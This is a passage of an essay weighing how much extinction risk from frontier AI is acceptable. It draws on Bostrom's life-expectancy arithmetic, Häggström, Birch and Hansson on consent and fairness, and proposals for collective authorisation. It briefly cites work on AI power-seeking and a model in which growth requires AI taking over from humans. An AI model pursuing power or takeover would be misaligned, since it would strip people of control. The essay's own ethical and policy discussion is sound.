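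A useful limit would therefore cover all developers over a fixed period, and someone would have to divide the permitted risk among them. The benefits also need to be assessed together, so a company cannot justify its tenth model by pointing to cures that its ninth could already help to find.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Any such limit is hard to apply while informed people disagree so widely about the risk. Aaronson's forecast was 2 percent. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits and cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put it at 10 to 25 percent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI were weak, problems such as poverty, global health and climate change might deserve relatively more attention.

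In the earlier illustration, frontier AI removed 6 points of other danger. Compared with doing nothing, it would reduce the total danger on Aaronson's forecast and increase it on Amodei's. Averaging the two forecasts would hide this disagreement, which is the one that matters most. Birch argues that even fairly thin evidence is enough to take a threat seriously when it could affect all of humanity. That is a reason to take precautions, but it does not show how burdensome they should be.

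Häggström describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project faced this kind of doubt when they considered whether the first nuclear test, in July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test.

A good outcome does not show that a decision was right. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy vehicle crosses it. If the bridge had a 50 percent chance of collapsing, most people would think the decision wrong even if the bridge held. Likewise, the fact that past AI releases caused no catastrophe does not show that developers were right to take the risk.

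### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a more capable AI might cure. Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting.

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would still be 33 percent.

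These limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. On his figures, each person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a year's delay. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 percent risk from AI to below about 18 percent. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

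He recognises that most people would refuse a coin toss that might double their remaining lifespan or kill them. Allowing for this caution makes the best delay somewhat longer. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, because the paper leaves out other important factors, such as future generations, whose lives extinction would prevent.

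Average life expectancy is also a questionable basis for deciding what people may do to one another. A gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years has the same average as a lottery that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Someone might be tempted by the gamble and still consider the lottery mass murder.

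Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and someone with a terminal illness might well answer differently.

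*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. In the model, human decisions hold back the economy, so growth accelerates massively only if AI takes over. This assumption rules out any safer way to get the same growth, which is what a necessity test would check for.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Opponents of AI can also push expected values too far. Häggström notes that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths if one counts 10¹⁶ possible future people. On some larger estimates of the future population, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. But the chance that crossing a street somehow sets off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that. Häggström therefore does not rely on future lives and thinks the danger to people now alive is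 reason enough to act.

Hansson explains why expected deaths are a better guide to risks spread over many accidents than to a unique event. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. For a unique event, suppose one option has a 0.1 percent chance of killing 50 people and another has a 10 percent chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths, but nobody can know which option would actually kill fewer people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by expected deaths in a single choice like this.

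Such doubts might excuse a developer whose model carries a one-in-a-million risk, but they are little help to one who accepts a 2 percent risk, only slightly less than the chance of rolling a double six. They also weaken any case for AI that depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### Consent without a veto

Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, but that this right can be overridden. If exposure always required actual consent, anyone could stop a neighbour from driving or heating a house with coal, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

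Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would protect individuals too little. Suppose a repairer can stop a gas leak at a factory but would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairer in means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairer in, because doing so would be unfair to the repairer.

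We also can't require every risky act to benefit each person it endangers, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrians along the way. But those pedestrians may drive too, or use goods from factories that endanger somebody else. Hansson would therefore allow exposing people to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage. This rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off for it.

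Frontier AI fits this rule poorly. Drivers endanger one another, but most people cannot impose a comparable risk on an AI company, so the company would have to make the exchange fair through benefits, which are uncertain and may be very unequal. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides whether to take it. The head of an AI company does all three, while a farmer without internet access bears the risk, has no say, and may benefit only if new cures reach the village or pandemics become less likely.

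The acceptable risk also depends on age. Suppose successful AI would give everyone 20 more years of life. By Bostrom's method, an 80-year-old with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept only 25 percent. Bostrom agrees that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

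### Who could authorise the risk

If individuals cannot have a veto, a collective decision must replace their consent. Häggström calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote. The US Congress represents Americans, but a catastrophe caused by an American company would also kill people who cannot vote in US elections. Governments joining a treaty among many countries would together represent more of those people, though some governments do not answer to their voters.

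Majority approval is not enough by itself, because older voters could risk children's lives and healthy voters could block research that sick people need. Birch's first test and Hansson's demand for fairness would both limit what a majority can approve.

A citizens' assembly could, for example, recommend how much total risk developers may impose over the next five years. Its members should hear from patients as well as safety researchers and compare several plans, including narrow systems and a slower schedule. If they could only approve or reject a finished model, they could not choose a safer project.

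People who want to halt AI need a mandate too. A dying patient who would take Bostrom's gamble has not agreed to a ban, just as the farmer has not agreed to the risk. Birch argues that restricting research does not violate anyone's right to life merely because it delays medical breakthroughs. But the ban may still shorten the patient's life, and whoever approves it owes the patient an explanation.
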